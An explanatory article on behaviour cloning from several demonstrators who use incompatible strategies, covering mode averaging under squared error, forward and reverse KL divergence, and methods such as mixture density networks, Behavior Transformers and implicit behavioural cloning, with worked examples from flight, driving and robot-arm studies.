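# Behaviour cloning from several experts: averaging, mixing and losing distinct strategies

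## Behaviour cloning and what it means for experts to differ

Behaviour cloning trains a machine to do a task by copying people who can already do it. Engineers record what a skilled person does in each situation, and a learning program finds a rule that reproduces those choices. The method dates from 1990, when Michie, Bain and Hayes-Michie used it to balance a pole. It suits skills that people exercise without conscious thought and so cannot explain, as Sammut (1996) argued in *Automatic construction of reactive control systems using symbolic machine learning*, a review of the early applications. Developers now use it to train robot arms and to teach language models to answer questions.

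When the recordings come from several people who do the same task in incompatible ways, the machine may blend their methods, alternate between them or lose all but one. The outcome depends on how it is trained and used.

### Three pilots and one flight plan

The difficulty appeared early, in *Learning to Fly* (Sammut, Hurst and colleagues, 1992). The researchers modified a flight simulator to log each control movement together with the state of the aircraft. Three people each flew the same seven-stage plan 30 times, from take-off and a climb to 2,000 feet, through two turns, to a landing on the starting runway. Each flight produced up to 1,000 logged actions, for a total of about 90,000.

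A program called C4.5 turned the logs into decision trees, which are chains of if-then tests that end in a control setting. It built four trees for each stage, one each for the rollers, the thrust, the flaps and the elevators, which pitch the nose up or down. The elevator tree for one pilot's take-off was very short. Once the aircraft was moving, the tree pulled the stick back until the nose was more than 4 degrees above the horizon, and then levelled the stick. Because of a built-in reaction delay, the nose ended up at about 11 degrees, close to where the pilot usually put it.

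Pilots can fly the same plan in different ways. To hold altitude, for example, a pilot can adjust the throttle, since a faster aircraft gets more lift and climbs even with its nose level, or keep making small corrections with the elevators. Sammut and colleagues therefore trained a separate autopilot for each pilot, and Bain and Sammut (2001), in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, later explained that this made the learning task simpler. Because nothing links the elevator tree to the thrust tree, pooling the logs could have led one tree to copy a pilot who relied on the elevators and the other to copy a pilot who relied on the throttle. The autopilot would then have corrected a single loss of height twice.

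Because a separate autopilot was trained for each pilot, each one learned from only about a third of the data. This approach also works only when the log records which pilot was flying.

### Situations, actions and policies

In modern terms, the *situation*, $s$, is everything recorded about the circumstances at one moment, which in the flight study includes altitude, airspeed and heading. The *action*, $a$, is what the person did. A *demonstration* is one recorded run of situations and actions, here a single flight, and a *demonstrator* is the person who supplied it. A *policy* is the rule that maps situations to actions. The flight study's policy, in 1992, was a set of 28 decision trees; today a policy is usually a neural network.

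Some policies output a single action for each situation. Others output probabilities over actions, and their target is the *conditional distribution* $p(a \mid s)$, which gives the frequency of each action among the records for situation $s$. Suppose that a pooled flight log has 300 entries for an aircraft slightly too low in level flight, and that the pilot raises the nose in 200 of them and adds power in the other 100. The conditional distribution for that situation puts two thirds on raising the nose and one third on adding power. In general,

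$$p(a \mid s) = \sum_i w_i(s)\, \pi_i(a \mid s),$$

where $\pi_i$ is the policy of demonstrator $i$ and $w_i(s)$ is the fraction of the entries for $s$ that this demonstrator supplied. The weights count entries, not people. The 1992 simulator logged an entry only when a control changed, so a pilot who kept nudging the elevators would fill more of a pooled log than one who seldom touched the throttle.

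Training adjusts the policy to lower a *loss*, a number that measures how badly it fits the demonstrations. For a policy $\pi_\theta$ that outputs probabilities, the standard loss is the average of $-\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ over the recorded pairs, which is low when the policy gives high probability to what the demonstrators did. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) points out that, with unlimited data, minimising this loss is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence between the experts' distribution and the policy's. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and its value depends on the order of the two. The best policy by this standard copies the proportions in the data, regardless of what produced them.

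The loss does not measure whether the aircraft lands safely. *Deep Generative Models in Robotics* (Urain, Mandlekar and colleagues, 2024) lists this mismatch between resembling the data and succeeding at the task as one of the main problems of learning from demonstrations.

Supervised fine-tuning is behaviour cloning for language models. A model that has already learned to predict text from a very large collection trains further on prompts with answers that people wrote. The situation is the prompt plus the answer so far, and the action is the next word or fragment of a word.

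Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations. The policy produces its own actions, a person or program scores the results, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. Developers often run it after behaviour cloning. Urain and colleagues suggest this order as one way to bring the training objective closer to success at the task.

### When experts' actions form separate groups

"The experts disagree" can mean many things, and Datres and colleagues give it a precise form. Take one situation $s$ and the support of the experts' distribution, which is roughly the set of actions that experts ever take there. The distribution is *multimodal* if this support falls into two or more sets $C_1(s), \dots, C_K(s)$ with a gap between every pair:

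$$\operatorname{supp}\, p(\cdot \mid s) \subseteq \bigcup_{k=1}^{K} C_k(s), \qquad \min_{k \neq k'} \operatorname{dist}\big(C_k(s), C_{k'}(s)\big) > 0.$$

A standard example is a robot arm that can bring its hand to the same point with two quite different sets of joint angles. Each set is one valid strategy, or *mode*. Joint angles halfway between the two may put the hand somewhere else.

The definition applies to one situation at a time. Pilots who disagree about level flight may agree about take-off. Demonstrators can also follow very different routes without making any situation multimodal for long, because the situation soon shows which route they are on. *Hetero-Associative Visuomotor Memory* (November 2026) includes a small test of this in a simulated task where scripted operators carry an object past a wall. The policy recalls similar recorded moments and blends their actions. Blending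 improved success by 9.0 percentage points when operators passed the wall on opposite sides, and by 11.3 in the comparison condition. The opposite routes did little harm because the position already distinguished them.

The definition has two limits. The analyst decides what counts as "valid", and the formula doesn't test that judgment, so a cluster of repeated mistakes satisfies the inequality as well as a cluster of good technique. The gap also shows only that no expert acted there, not that acting there would fail. Combining half a throttle correction with half an elevator correction might hold altitude, but steering midway between the left and right sides of a wall causes a crash.

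Human recordings seldom have empty gaps between distinct groups of actions, because unsteady hands scatter the recorded actions around the intended ones. With real data, a mode is therefore better understood as a cluster of probable actions. Datres and colleagues found few such clusters in the standard simulated benchmarks for robots.

### Four sources of variation

Pooled recordings vary for at least four reasons, and the right response differs from one to another.

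Experts may use different strategies that are equally good. A policy can then keep all of them or settle on one, but it should not blend strategies that do not work in combination. It can be hard to tell whether experts differ in strategy or in skill, even when the choice is between holding altitude with the throttle and holding it with the elevators. Sammut describes the throttle as the "preferred" way, and a flying instructor might have attributed the difference to skill.

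Experts also differ in skill, and these differences often come with differences in strategy. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) note in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* that less proficient operators of a robot arm take longer, move less steadily and miss grasps. It makes sense to favour the better operators here, because keeping every mode would preserve bad habits.

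Averaging helps against random noise, which makes one person act differently on two occasions for no good reason. The flight logs contained many spurious movements caused by inattention and inconsistency, and C4.5 removed much of their effect by pruning branches that rested on few examples. The resulting autopilot flew very smoothly. Sammut calls this the "clean-up effect" and also reports it for a simulated container crane, where the clone outperformed the person who had trained it.

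The last source is information that the expert had and the record lacks. Urain and colleagues give the example of details that a person catches in peripheral vision but a robot's cameras miss. The 1992 study had this problem with timing, because pilots need at least a second to respond to something sudden and often act on where they expect the aircraft to be. Sammut and colleagues paired each action with the state of the aircraft a little earlier, but they could not find out what the pilot had responded to. Missing information can make one consistent strategy look like two. A policy that picks between them at random will often be wrong, because only one was right on each occasion.

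### Why the record alone often cannot tell them apart

Half the records of a situation may show a left turn and half a right turn for several reasons. Two equally good experts may have different habits, or one of the two may be a poor driver. A single expert may be choosing at random, or may be responding each time to a road sign outside the camera's view. All four cases can produce the same conditional distribution of actions, so a loss that depends only on the recorded pairs of situation and action has the same minimum in each, and more data of the same kind will not help tell them apart.

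Knowing who gave each demonstration helps narrow down why demonstrations differ, because it shows whether the disagreement is between people or within one person. It doesn't show whether two people differ in style or in skill. Longer histories also help, because a habit tends to persist while a slip of the hand usually doesn't, but a hidden road sign can persist too.

Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, work out how much one must assume to make progress. Their example is an airline whose experts set prices with knowledge of seasons and events that the dataset omits. Fluctuating operating costs, which the experts do not know at the time, also move the final price. The recorded action is then

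$$a_t = \pi_E(s_t, u_t^{o}) + u_t^{\varepsilon},$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy, $u_t^{o}$ is what only the expert knew and $u_t^{\varepsilon}$ is noise hidden from everyone. Without further assumptions one generally cannot recover $\pi_E$, and if the noise is correlated across the whole run, one cannot separate intended actions from noise.

Shao and colleagues get further by assuming that the noise is added to the action and that noise at moments $k$ steps apart is independent. History from at least $k$ steps back then carries information about the intended action but none about the current noise. Their method uses this to remove the noise, but it can't recover information that the expert had and the learner lacks. It recovers only the average intended action given the history, taken over everything the expert might have known.

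Separating skill from preference takes a different kind of evidence. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, studied how radiologists diagnosed pneumonia, using 5.5 million chest X-rays from emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration. Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. Radiologists could differ this much because some read the images more accurately than others, or because they disagree about how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm.

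Chan and colleagues could separate the two causes because patients reached radiologists almost at random, and because some patients sent home without a diagnosis returned with pneumonia within ten days. Radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases, whereas they would have missed fewer if all the radiologists had been equally skilled. Chan and colleagues estimate that skill explains 39% of the variation in decisions. They also find that the two causes interact, since a less accurate radiologist has good reason to diagnose more freely when missing a case of pneumonia is worse than diagnosing one that isn't there.

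Behaviour cloning datasets often have neither feature, so researchers make an assumption instead. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) models every demonstrator as a blend of the same two patterns of behaviour, one optimal and one suboptimal, weighted by that person's overall expertise. Under that model, two people with the same weight must behave alike. If one expert always passes an obstacle on the left and an equally good one always passes on the right, the model can fit them only by giving one a lower weight. The opposite assumption, that every cluster is a strategy worth keeping, fails just as badly when some clusters are mistakes.

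Experiments can avoid the guess by creating the variation on purpose. The wall task in *Hetero-Associative Visuomotor Memory* does this because disagreement, data density and operator skill all changed together in the paper's other benchmarks.

### Four possible outcomes

Suppose the demonstrators really do use different strategies, with half passing a wall on the left and half on the right. In *mode averaging*, the policy outputs an action between the two and heads for the wall. In *mixture behaviour*, it goes left on some runs and right on others, at roughly the rates in the data. In *switching partway*, it starts towards one side and changes to the other before clearing the wall. In *strategy collapse*, a policy that could previously pass on either side ends up always passing on the same one.

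## Why squared error averages incompatible strategies

Mode averaging can happen even when every demonstrator is good at the task, because it results from how training scores a single predicted action. For example, a dataset might contain recordings of drivers approaching an obstacle in the middle of the road. In 60% of the recordings the driver steers to −1 and passes on the left, and in the other 40% the driver steers to +1 and passes on the right. A car that steers close to 0 hits the obstacle, and nothing in the recordings shows in advance which way a driver will go.

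A regression policy must output one number, $y$, in this situation. The usual loss is *squared error*, the square of the distance between $y$ and the recorded action, averaged over the records. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists it among the losses for behaviour cloning, along with absolute error, which uses the distance without squaring it.

### The best single answer is the mean

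For the obstacle, the average squared error is

$$L(y) = 0.6\,(y+1)^2 + 0.4\,(y-1)^2 = (y+0.2)^2 + 0.96.$$

The lowest possible loss is 0.96, at $y = -0.2$, where the car hits the obstacle. Always steering left gives a loss of 1.6, and always steering right gives 2.4. These safe answers have higher losses because squaring penalises large misses heavily. Steering left matches 60% of the records exactly, but it misses the rest by 2, and each of those misses has a squared error of 4.

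Bishop (1994), in *Mixture Density Networks*, derived the general result. Let $f(s)$ be the policy's output and let $m(s)$ be the conditional mean, which is the average of the actions recorded in situation $s$. Write the error $f(s) - a$ as $(f(s) - m(s)) + (m(s) - a)$ and square it. The cross term averages to zero, because deviations from a mean cancel, and two terms remain:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|f(s)-a\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|f(s)-m(s)\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|a-m(s)\|^2.$$

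Only the first term depends on the policy, and it reaches zero when $f(s) = m(s)$. The second term is the variance of the recorded actions. The result assumes unlimited data and a network flexible enough to fit any function, so collecting more recordings or training a larger network brings the output closer to −0.2.

*Primary-Fine Decoupling for Action Generation in Robotic Imitation* (2026) splits the leftover variance further, into the scatter within each mode and the distance between the modes. The drivers in the example have perfectly steady hands, so the whole 0.96 comes from the distance between left and right. An engineer who sees only the loss cannot tell this from a single driver with a very unsteady hand. (The paper calls the averaging "mode collapse", a name that other authors use for losing all modes but one.)

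Machado and Antonelo (2026) note in *Diffusion-2BC* that a finite network may miss the theoretical optimum, the mean, and settle on one mode instead. They tested squared error on the simulated claw machine from *Imitating Human Behaviour with Diffusion Models* (2023). The policy sees an image containing one or more toys and picks a point to grab, and each demonstration is a random point on one of the toys. After training on 20,000 examples, the squared-error policy picked points at an average distance of 4.02 from the nearest toy. A diffusion policy, which samples from a learned distribution, averaged 0.68. The test used only seven new images, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but the gap is in the direction the theory predicts.

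Machado and Antonelo's driving test gave the opposite result. At its best checkpoint, the squared-error policy travelled 124.9 units on average, against 51.9 for the plain diffusion policy, and it took the same path on every run. Averaging would be expected to do damage here, because the training routes parted at junctions and the policy had no planned route to follow. They trained only two models of each kind, but a squared-error policy can evidently get through some junctions without averaging the routes.

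### A Gaussian policy has the same centre

Policies that output probabilities can fail in the same way. Many of them use a Gaussian, a bell curve with a centre $\mu(s)$ and a spread $\sigma$. For one control, the standard loss is then

$$-\log \pi(a \mid s) = \frac{(a-\mu(s))^2}{2\sigma^2} + \log \sigma + \tfrac{1}{2}\log 2\pi.$$

The centre appears only in the squared term, so the best centre is again the conditional mean. Bishop also shows that the best $\sigma^2$ equals the remaining squared error. In the obstacle example, this gives a bell curve centred on −0.2 with a standard deviation of about 0.98. If the obstacle blocks everything between −0.5 and 0.5, about 38% of the actions sampled from this policy cause a crash, while using the centre as the output causes one every time.

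Averaging does no harm when the policy chooses from a list of options. If left is encoded as (1, 0) and right as (0, 1), and 60% of the records go left, the records average to (0.6, 0.4), which is the correct probability of each option. Bishop makes this point about classification. Because the averaging applies to probabilities instead of steering angles, the car still goes either left or right. Always taking the most probable option returns the majority's choice, as happens with text and chess models.

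### Absolute error picks the median

Replacing squared error with absolute error changes the answer. For any $y$ between −1 and +1, the loss at the obstacle is

$$0.6\,(1+y) + 0.4\,(1-y) = 1 + 0.2\,y,$$

which is lowest at $y = -1$. In general the best answer is the median, the value with half the records on each side. The car passes safely on the left every time, and the policy never goes right.

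This depends on the majority. At an even split, the loss is 1 for every value from −1 to +1, so driving into the obstacle has the same loss as passing it. Scatter in the recordings also moves the median towards 0. If each driver's steering varies around the intended value with a standard deviation of 0.1, the median is about −0.90 when 60% go left and about −0.79 when 51% do. The majority may also change from one stretch of road to the next. The best output then jumps from −1 to +1, and a network whose output varies smoothly has to pass through 0 on the way.

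With several controls, the median can also combine strategies. Suppose three pilots contribute equal numbers of records and correct a loss of height in different ways, one with the throttle, one with the elevators and one with the flaps. Each control stays still in two thirds of the records, so its median movement is zero. A policy that applies these medians moves none of the controls, and the aircraft keeps sinking.

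Some recent robot models still use absolute error. OpenVLA-OFT, which turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements, switched to it from a loss over discrete actions, according to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). *Bridging Embodiment Gaps* (2025) reports that OpenVLA-OFT outperformed two generative policies, π0 and RDT-1B, on standard robot benchmarks. But OpenVLA-OFT differs from those policies in more than its loss, and Datres and colleagues found few situations with separate modes in the simulated benchmarks they examined. The result is therefore weak evidence of how absolute error performs when experts are evenly split between strategies.

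### A robot arm that overshoots

Bishop's main demonstration used a simulated arm with two links, of lengths 0.8 and 0.2. The arm can reach many points with two different pairs of joint angles, one with the elbow up and one with the elbow down. Bishop drew 1,000 random pairs of joint angles, calculated the hand's position for each, and trained a network with squared error to predict the angles from the position.

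For a target 0.9 from the base, the two solutions have angles of about 114 and 246 degrees between the links, and both occur equally often in the data. Their average is 180 degrees, which straightens the arm and puts the hand 1.0 from the base, past the target. Bishop found this error throughout the region that the arm can reach in both ways, with the hand ending up at the outer limit of its reach. Networks with 5 to 30 hidden units did about equally well, so a shortage of capacity was not the cause.

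Over the whole test set, the root-mean-square error was 0.0578. Bishop's remedy, a mixture density network that outputs several weighted bell curves instead of one, reduced it to 0.0053.

Ghahramani (1994), in *Solving inverse problems using an EM approach to density estimation*, showed that the fault can lie entirely in how a single answer is taken from a model, even when the model contains enough information to give a fairly good one. He fitted one probability model to the positions and joint angles of a three-joint arm with a total length of 2.5. Using the model's conditional mean gave an error of 1.128, nearly as large as the 1.211 from an ordinary network trained with squared error. Drawing a random sample from the same model cut the error to 0.247, and averaging only within the most probable component cut it to 0.134.

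### The two directions of KL divergence

KL divergence gives another way to see why a Gaussian policy ends up in the middle, and it suggests an alternative. With $p$ for the experts' distribution and $\pi$ for the policy, its two orders are:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim p}\left[\log \frac{p(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}\right], \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{p(a \mid s)}\right].$$

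The first is the *forward* direction, which standard behaviour cloning minimises. It averages over what the experts did, so the penalty is very large if the policy gives almost no probability to something they often do. Giving probability to actions that no expert would take is penalised only because it leaves less for the actions experts do take.

The *reverse* direction averages over the policy's actions, so it gives a large penalty for an action that no expert would take and only a small one for leaving out one of the experts' strategies.

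The obstacle shows how far apart the two can be. Let the drivers' hands waver with a standard deviation of 0.1, so that each strategy is a narrow bell curve, and compare three Gaussian policies:

| Policy | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Spread over both sides (centre −0.2, spread 0.98) | 1.6 | 18 |
| Left only (centre −1, spread 0.1) | 79 | 0.51 |
| Right only (centre +1, spread 0.1) | 119 | 0.92 |

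The spread-out policy scores far better under the forward direction, although it often steers into the obstacle. Passing on the left scores better under the reverse direction, where the penalty for leaving out the right is only $\log(1/0.6)$, or 0.51.

In *Divergence measures and message passing*, Minka (2005) describes both patterns for a single Gaussian fitted to a two-peaked distribution. The forward fit matches the mean and variance of the whole distribution. The reverse fit settles on one peak, and the best fit is to the peak with the most total probability, even if the other is taller. In a related example, he finds a local minimum at each mode, so training that starts near the less common strategy can stay there. Reverse KL therefore favours the most common strategy or the one nearest the starting point, so the policy may copy the 60% who go left even if they are the worse drivers.

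Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, argue that copying one strategy is enough for many tasks and that a policy too simple to fit all the data should at least fail safely. They tested this on two small problems where they could list every policy and calculate its divergence exactly. In one, the expert chose two of three actions equally often, and a policy could always take the first, always take the second, or mix all three. Minimising forward KL produced the mixture, which sometimes took the action the expert never chose, while minimising reverse KL produced a policy that always took one of the expert's actions. In the other, a small grid with an undesirable centre square, minimising reverse KL again produced a policy that kept to one of the expert's routes. This preference for a single route weakened only when the controls were very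 noisy.

Their larger simulated tasks say nothing about multimodality, because the demonstrations there had a single mode.

*Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) notes that researchers often recommend reverse KL for imitation because averaged behaviour can be dangerous. Reverse KL is harder to use because it needs the experts' probability for each action the policy takes, which the recordings do not contain. Forward KL needs only the policy's probability for each recorded action, which the program can calculate. Ke and colleagues estimate the divergence by training a second network to compare the expert's behaviour with the policy's, which requires running the policy. They also describe versions that query an expert during training, and they warn that an accurate estimate may need exponentially many samples.

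Forward KL alone does not cause averaging. If the policy can form two peaks, it can match the drivers exactly, and both divergences fall to zero. Even a single-peaked policy need not end up in the middle. Stephenson and Broderick (2016), in *Understanding Covariance Estimates in Expectation Propagation*, prove that when two identical modes have equal weight, the best position for the policy's centre depends on the shape of its density. If the logarithm of the density is concave, meaning that it falls ever more steeply away from the centre, as a Gaussian's does, centring the policy midway is at least as good as centring it on one mode. If the logarithm is convex, centring it on one mode is better.

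Suppose half the records show steering left around the obstacle and half show steering right. The midpoint misses every record by 1, while steering left matches half of them and misses the other half by 2. If the loss is the distance raised to the power $k$, the average loss is 1 for the midpoint and $2^k/2$ for steering left. With squared error ($k=2$), steering left has a loss of 2, so the midpoint is better. With absolute error ($k=1$), both have a loss of 1. With the square root of the distance ($k=1/2$), steering left has a loss of about 0.71, so keeping to one side is better.

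### A navigation test with two destinations

*ABC* (Hudson, Durugkar and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the failure on a complete task. A simulated point starts in the bottom left corner of a square and can earn its reward at the top left or the bottom right. Touching a black square in the centre ends the run. 1,000 demonstrations go to the top left and another 1,000 go to the bottom right.

Behaviour cloning with a Gaussian policy earned average rewards of 758 and 779 when trained on either set of demonstrations alone, slightly above the demonstrations' own. It scored 0.22 when trained on both sets together. Each set was good enough to learn from, so the failure came from combining them.

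The paper's alternative, Adversarial Behavioral Cloning, scored 758 on the combined data. It trains a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish recorded actions from other actions in the same situation, and adjusts the policy towards actions that the discriminator classifies as recorded. Actions between the two strategies don't appear in the record, so the discriminator gives them low scores and the policy moves towards one of the strategies. In a simpler test with recorded actions clustered at −1 and +1, ordinary behaviour cloning output −0.07, while the adversarial version reached one of the clusters. This behaviour resembles that of reverse KL, although Hudson and colleagues left the exact relation for later work.

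They designed the task so that compromising between the destinations at the start would make the policy fail, and they did not compare their method with a policy that can represent both destinations. The test shows how much damage averaging can do, but not how often ordinary recordings lead to it.

### When averaging does no harm

Averaging is safe when the valid actions form a *convex* set, meaning that every point on a straight line between two valid actions is also valid. Ghahramani states that if the set is not convex, the least-squares answer may fall outside it. He credits Jordan and Rumelhart (1992) with observing that this limits the accuracy of any direct least-squares method.

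For a single control, a convex set is a range without gaps. If any speed between 40 and 60 is safe on a bend, a policy can safely average a driver who takes it at 40 with one who takes it at 60. The policy still loses the difference between the drivers, which may matter if the goal is to reproduce both styles.

With several controls, averaging two valid actions can produce an invalid one even when no gap separates them. A three-joint arm can often move gradually from one posture to another while its hand stays in place, so the valid postures form a continuous curve. But the curve bends, so the average of two postures on it can put the hand somewhere else.

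Averaging is useful when the differences are errors that cancel. Bishop illustrates this with 1,000 points generated from

$$x = t + 0.3 \sin(2\pi t) + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise between −0.1 and 0.1. A small network trained with squared error to predict $x$ from $t$ recovers the underlying curve very well, because each $t$ has one correct $x$ and the noise averages out. Trained on the same points to predict $t$ from $x$, even a carefully tuned network does badly. Some values of $x$ now have three correct answers, and the network's prediction falls between them.

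The errors cancel only if they scatter evenly around the intended action. If a pilot's slips go in both directions, the clone flies smoothly, as in the early flight experiments, but if the pilot habitually pulls the stick too far, the clone learns to do the same. Random actions can also shift the mean away from the right action. If the right action is −1 and a third of the records are random values between −1 and +1, the mean moves to about −0.67.

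Hudson and colleagues tested this kind of contamination with a simulated one-legged hopping robot by adding 100 runs of random actions to 200 runs by a trained expert. The reward from ordinary behaviour cloning fell from 631 to 10, while the reward from the adversarial version, which follows the most common action instead of the mean, fell only from 622 to 527.

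## Policies that list or score the alternatives

A policy that outputs a single action, or a distribution with a single centre, averages the drivers' actions at the obstacle. By 2022 researchers had tried several ways to keep the alternatives distinct. Mixture density networks output several bell curves, Behavior Transformers sort actions into bins and choose a bin, and implicit behavioural cloning scores every possible action.

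### Mixture density networks

A mixture density network takes the situation $s$ as input and describes $m$ Gaussians, called components. Each has a weight $\alpha_i$, a centre $\mu_i$ and a width $\sigma_i$. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The probability density of an action is the weighted sum of the components, and the loss is its negative logarithm:

$$-\log \sum_{i=1}^{m} \alpha_i(s)\, \mathcal{N}\big(a;\, \mu_i(s), \sigma_i(s)^2\big).$$

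If the drivers' steering in the obstacle example varies with a standard deviation of 0.1 around each route, the best two-component network gives a weight of 0.6 to a Gaussian centred at −1 and 0.4 to one centred at +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. Its average loss is −0.21, compared with 1.40 for the best single Gaussian. Fewer than one in a million of its sampled actions hit the obstacle.

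Training reaches this fit by dividing the records among the components. Component $i$ takes a share of each recorded action equal to

$$r_i = \frac{\alpha_i\, \mathcal{N}(a; \mu_i, \sigma_i^2)}{\sum_j \alpha_j\, \mathcal{N}(a; \mu_j, \sigma_j^2)}.$$

Bishop shows that when the loss is at its minimum, each component's centre is the average of the recorded actions, weighted by these shares. Each component therefore still averages, but mostly over the actions near it.

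The trained network gives a distribution, and the engineer has to decide how to get an action from it. Sampling produces mixture behaviour, with 60% of cars going left. Taking the mean of the whole distribution gives −0.2 again, and the car crashes. The engineer can also use the centre of the most probable component, but "most probable" can mean the largest weight or the highest peak. Suppose the left-hand drivers vary by 0.2 and the right-hand drivers by 0.1. The left component has the larger weight, but the right one has the higher peak, since 0.4/0.1 is more than 0.6/0.2. Bishop recommends choosing by weight when the aim is to pick a branch, partly because sparse data can make a width artificially small.

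Choosing one component can also make the steering jump. If the majority changes from left to right further along the road, the two components' weights can cross gradually while their centres stay at −1 and +1. The output then jumps directly from −1 to +1.

### Components that merge or go unused

The engineer chooses the number of components before training, and it must be at least as large as the number of strategies in any one situation. With too few, some component has to cover two strategies and average them. Bishop expected extra components to do little harm, because the network can give them tiny weights or place several in the same spot. In his three-branched test problem, five components did about as well as three.

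Later work found training less reliable. *Overcoming Limitations of Mixture Density Networks* (2019) reports that these networks lose modes even with techniques to stabilize training. *Learning Mixture Density via Natural Gradient Expectation Maximization* (2026) describes slow convergence and a poor fit in which one component covers several modes, and shows this with just two Gaussians in two dimensions.

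The shares $r_i$ help explain why. If both components at the obstacle start with the same centre and width, each takes a constant share of every record, and both move towards the overall mean. Once they reach −0.2 with a width of 0.98, the loss has no slope that would separate them, although a much better fit exists. Random starting values usually make the components different enough to separate, but the slope nearby is shallow. A component that starts far from all the data has a share close to zero of every record, so training hardly moves it.

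Engineers can add terms to the loss to counter both problems. The network in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) has 15 components, with one penalty for using them unequally across a batch of records and another for letting them overlap. These penalties can make the network fit the data less well. With two components at the obstacle, equal use would mean a 50/50 split instead of the 60/40 split in the data. Fifteen equally used components could reproduce the 60/40 split with nine on the left and six on the right, but components on the same side would then overlap, which the second penalty discourages.

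Mixture density networks seem to do worse when given images. In *Implicit Behavioral Cloning*, Florence, Lynch and colleagues (2021) trained policies on 2,000 scripted demonstrations of a simulated arm pushing a block to a target. The mixture density network succeeded in every trial when given the exact positions of the objects, but in only 10% when given camera images. A squared-error policy succeeded in 87% of trials with camera images.

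### Behavior Transformers

In *Behavior Transformers*, Shafiullah, Cui and colleagues (2022) fix the centres before training the policy. They run k-means, a standard clustering method, on all the recorded actions to find $k$ centres $A_1, \dots, A_k$. They then represent each recorded action by the number of its nearest centre, called its *bin*, and an *offset*, which is the action minus that centre.

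The policy is a small transformer, the kind of network used in language models. It reads the last few observations and outputs a probability $p_j$ for each bin and a proposed offset $\hat{d}_j$ for each bin. If the recorded action falls in bin $b$ with offset $d$, the two losses are

$$L_{\text{bin}} = -(1-p_b)^{\gamma} \log p_b, \qquad L_{\text{offset}} = \|d - \hat{d}_b\|^2,$$

and training minimises $L_{\text{bin}} + \lambda L_{\text{offset}}$, where $\lambda$ brings the two to a similar size. To act, the policy samples a bin and adds its offset to the centre.

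At the obstacle, two bins are enough, because k-means places the centres near −1 and +1 and the offset corrects the remaining error. The offset loss is squared error, but it compares only actions in the same bin, so it cannot average left with right, though it can still average two strategies that share a bin. k-means also clusters actions without regard to the situation, so a distinction that matters in one place may be lost if the actions are close together relative to the spread of the whole dataset.

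The factor $(1-p_b)^{\gamma}$ gives more weight in training to bins that have low probability under the policy, which helps with rare actions. It also changes the proportions. With $\gamma = 2$, the loss is lowest when the probability of steering left is about 0.54, not 0.6.

Shafiullah and colleagues tested the policy on three main simulated tasks. In the first, a car uses camera images to drive around a block of buildings. It learns from 100 demonstrations, half going left and half going right. In the second, a robot arm pushes two blocks into two squares. A script supplied 1,000 demonstrations, choosing at random which block to push first and which square to push it to. The third takes place in a kitchen and uses 566 demonstrations recorded by people in virtual-reality headsets. Each demonstration is a sequence of four chores, such as moving a kettle or opening a cabinet. The policies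 used 32 bins for driving, 24 for block pushing and 64 for the kitchen.

| Policy | Car reaches goal | Car goes left / right | Both blocks in squares | Four kitchen chores done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 98% | 0% / 98% | 0% | 0% |
| Implicit behavioural cloning | 25% | 12% / 13% | 0% | 24% |
| Behavior Transformer | 98% | 34% / 64% | 71% | 44% |

Success rates alone can mislead, as the driving results show. The squared-error policy did as well as the Behavior Transformer but always went right, so it had lost the left route rather than averaged the two. The Behavior Transformer kept both routes but went right almost twice as often as left, although the demonstrations were evenly split. The bin loss does not explain this imbalance, because when the demonstrations are evenly split, an even split also minimises the loss. On block pushing, the Behavior Transformer's shares were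 closer to those in the demonstrations, with the red block first in 54% of runs and the green in 46%.

The squared-error baseline was a plain feedforward network, so it is less clear how much of this success came from the bins. When Shafiullah and colleagues removed the bins but kept the transformer, performance fell to 25% of the full model's on block pushing and 68% in the kitchen. It fell further, to 0% and 5%, when they kept the bins but replaced the transformer with a plain network, even with earlier observations as extra input. The transformer therefore contributed more to success than the bins did. But the bins mattered for variety, since without them the kitchen policy completed only parts of a single sequence of chores in 100 runs.

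Another variant used the same transformer with a mixture density output. It reached 83% of the full model's performance on block pushing and 86% in the kitchen, but only 30% on driving, the only task with images. The poor driving result matches the weakness in the test by Florence and colleagues.

The comparison dates from 2022 and includes no diffusion policy. Its main practical lesson is that increasing $k$, the number of bins, makes the offsets smaller but the choice of bin harder to learn. Removing the offsets cut performance by 22% on the kitchen task, compared with 5 or 6% on the other tasks. Each kitchen action has nine dimensions, so 64 centres can only cover the space coarsely.

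### Implicit behavioural cloning

Florence and colleagues replaced the list of options with a network that takes the situation and a candidate action as input and outputs one number, the *energy* $E(s,a)$, which should be low for actions that experts take. The policy searches for the action with the lowest energy. For tasks with few controls, the search starts with thousands of random candidates, keeps mostly those with low energy, shifts them slightly and repeats. After three rounds it returns the best one.

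Any number of actions can have low energy, so the network does not need a fixed number of components or bins. It can also represent sudden changes in the correct action. Florence and colleagues prove this by using the distance from a pair $(s,a)$ to the nearest correct pair as the energy, which is zero at every correct action and varies smoothly even where the correct action jumps.

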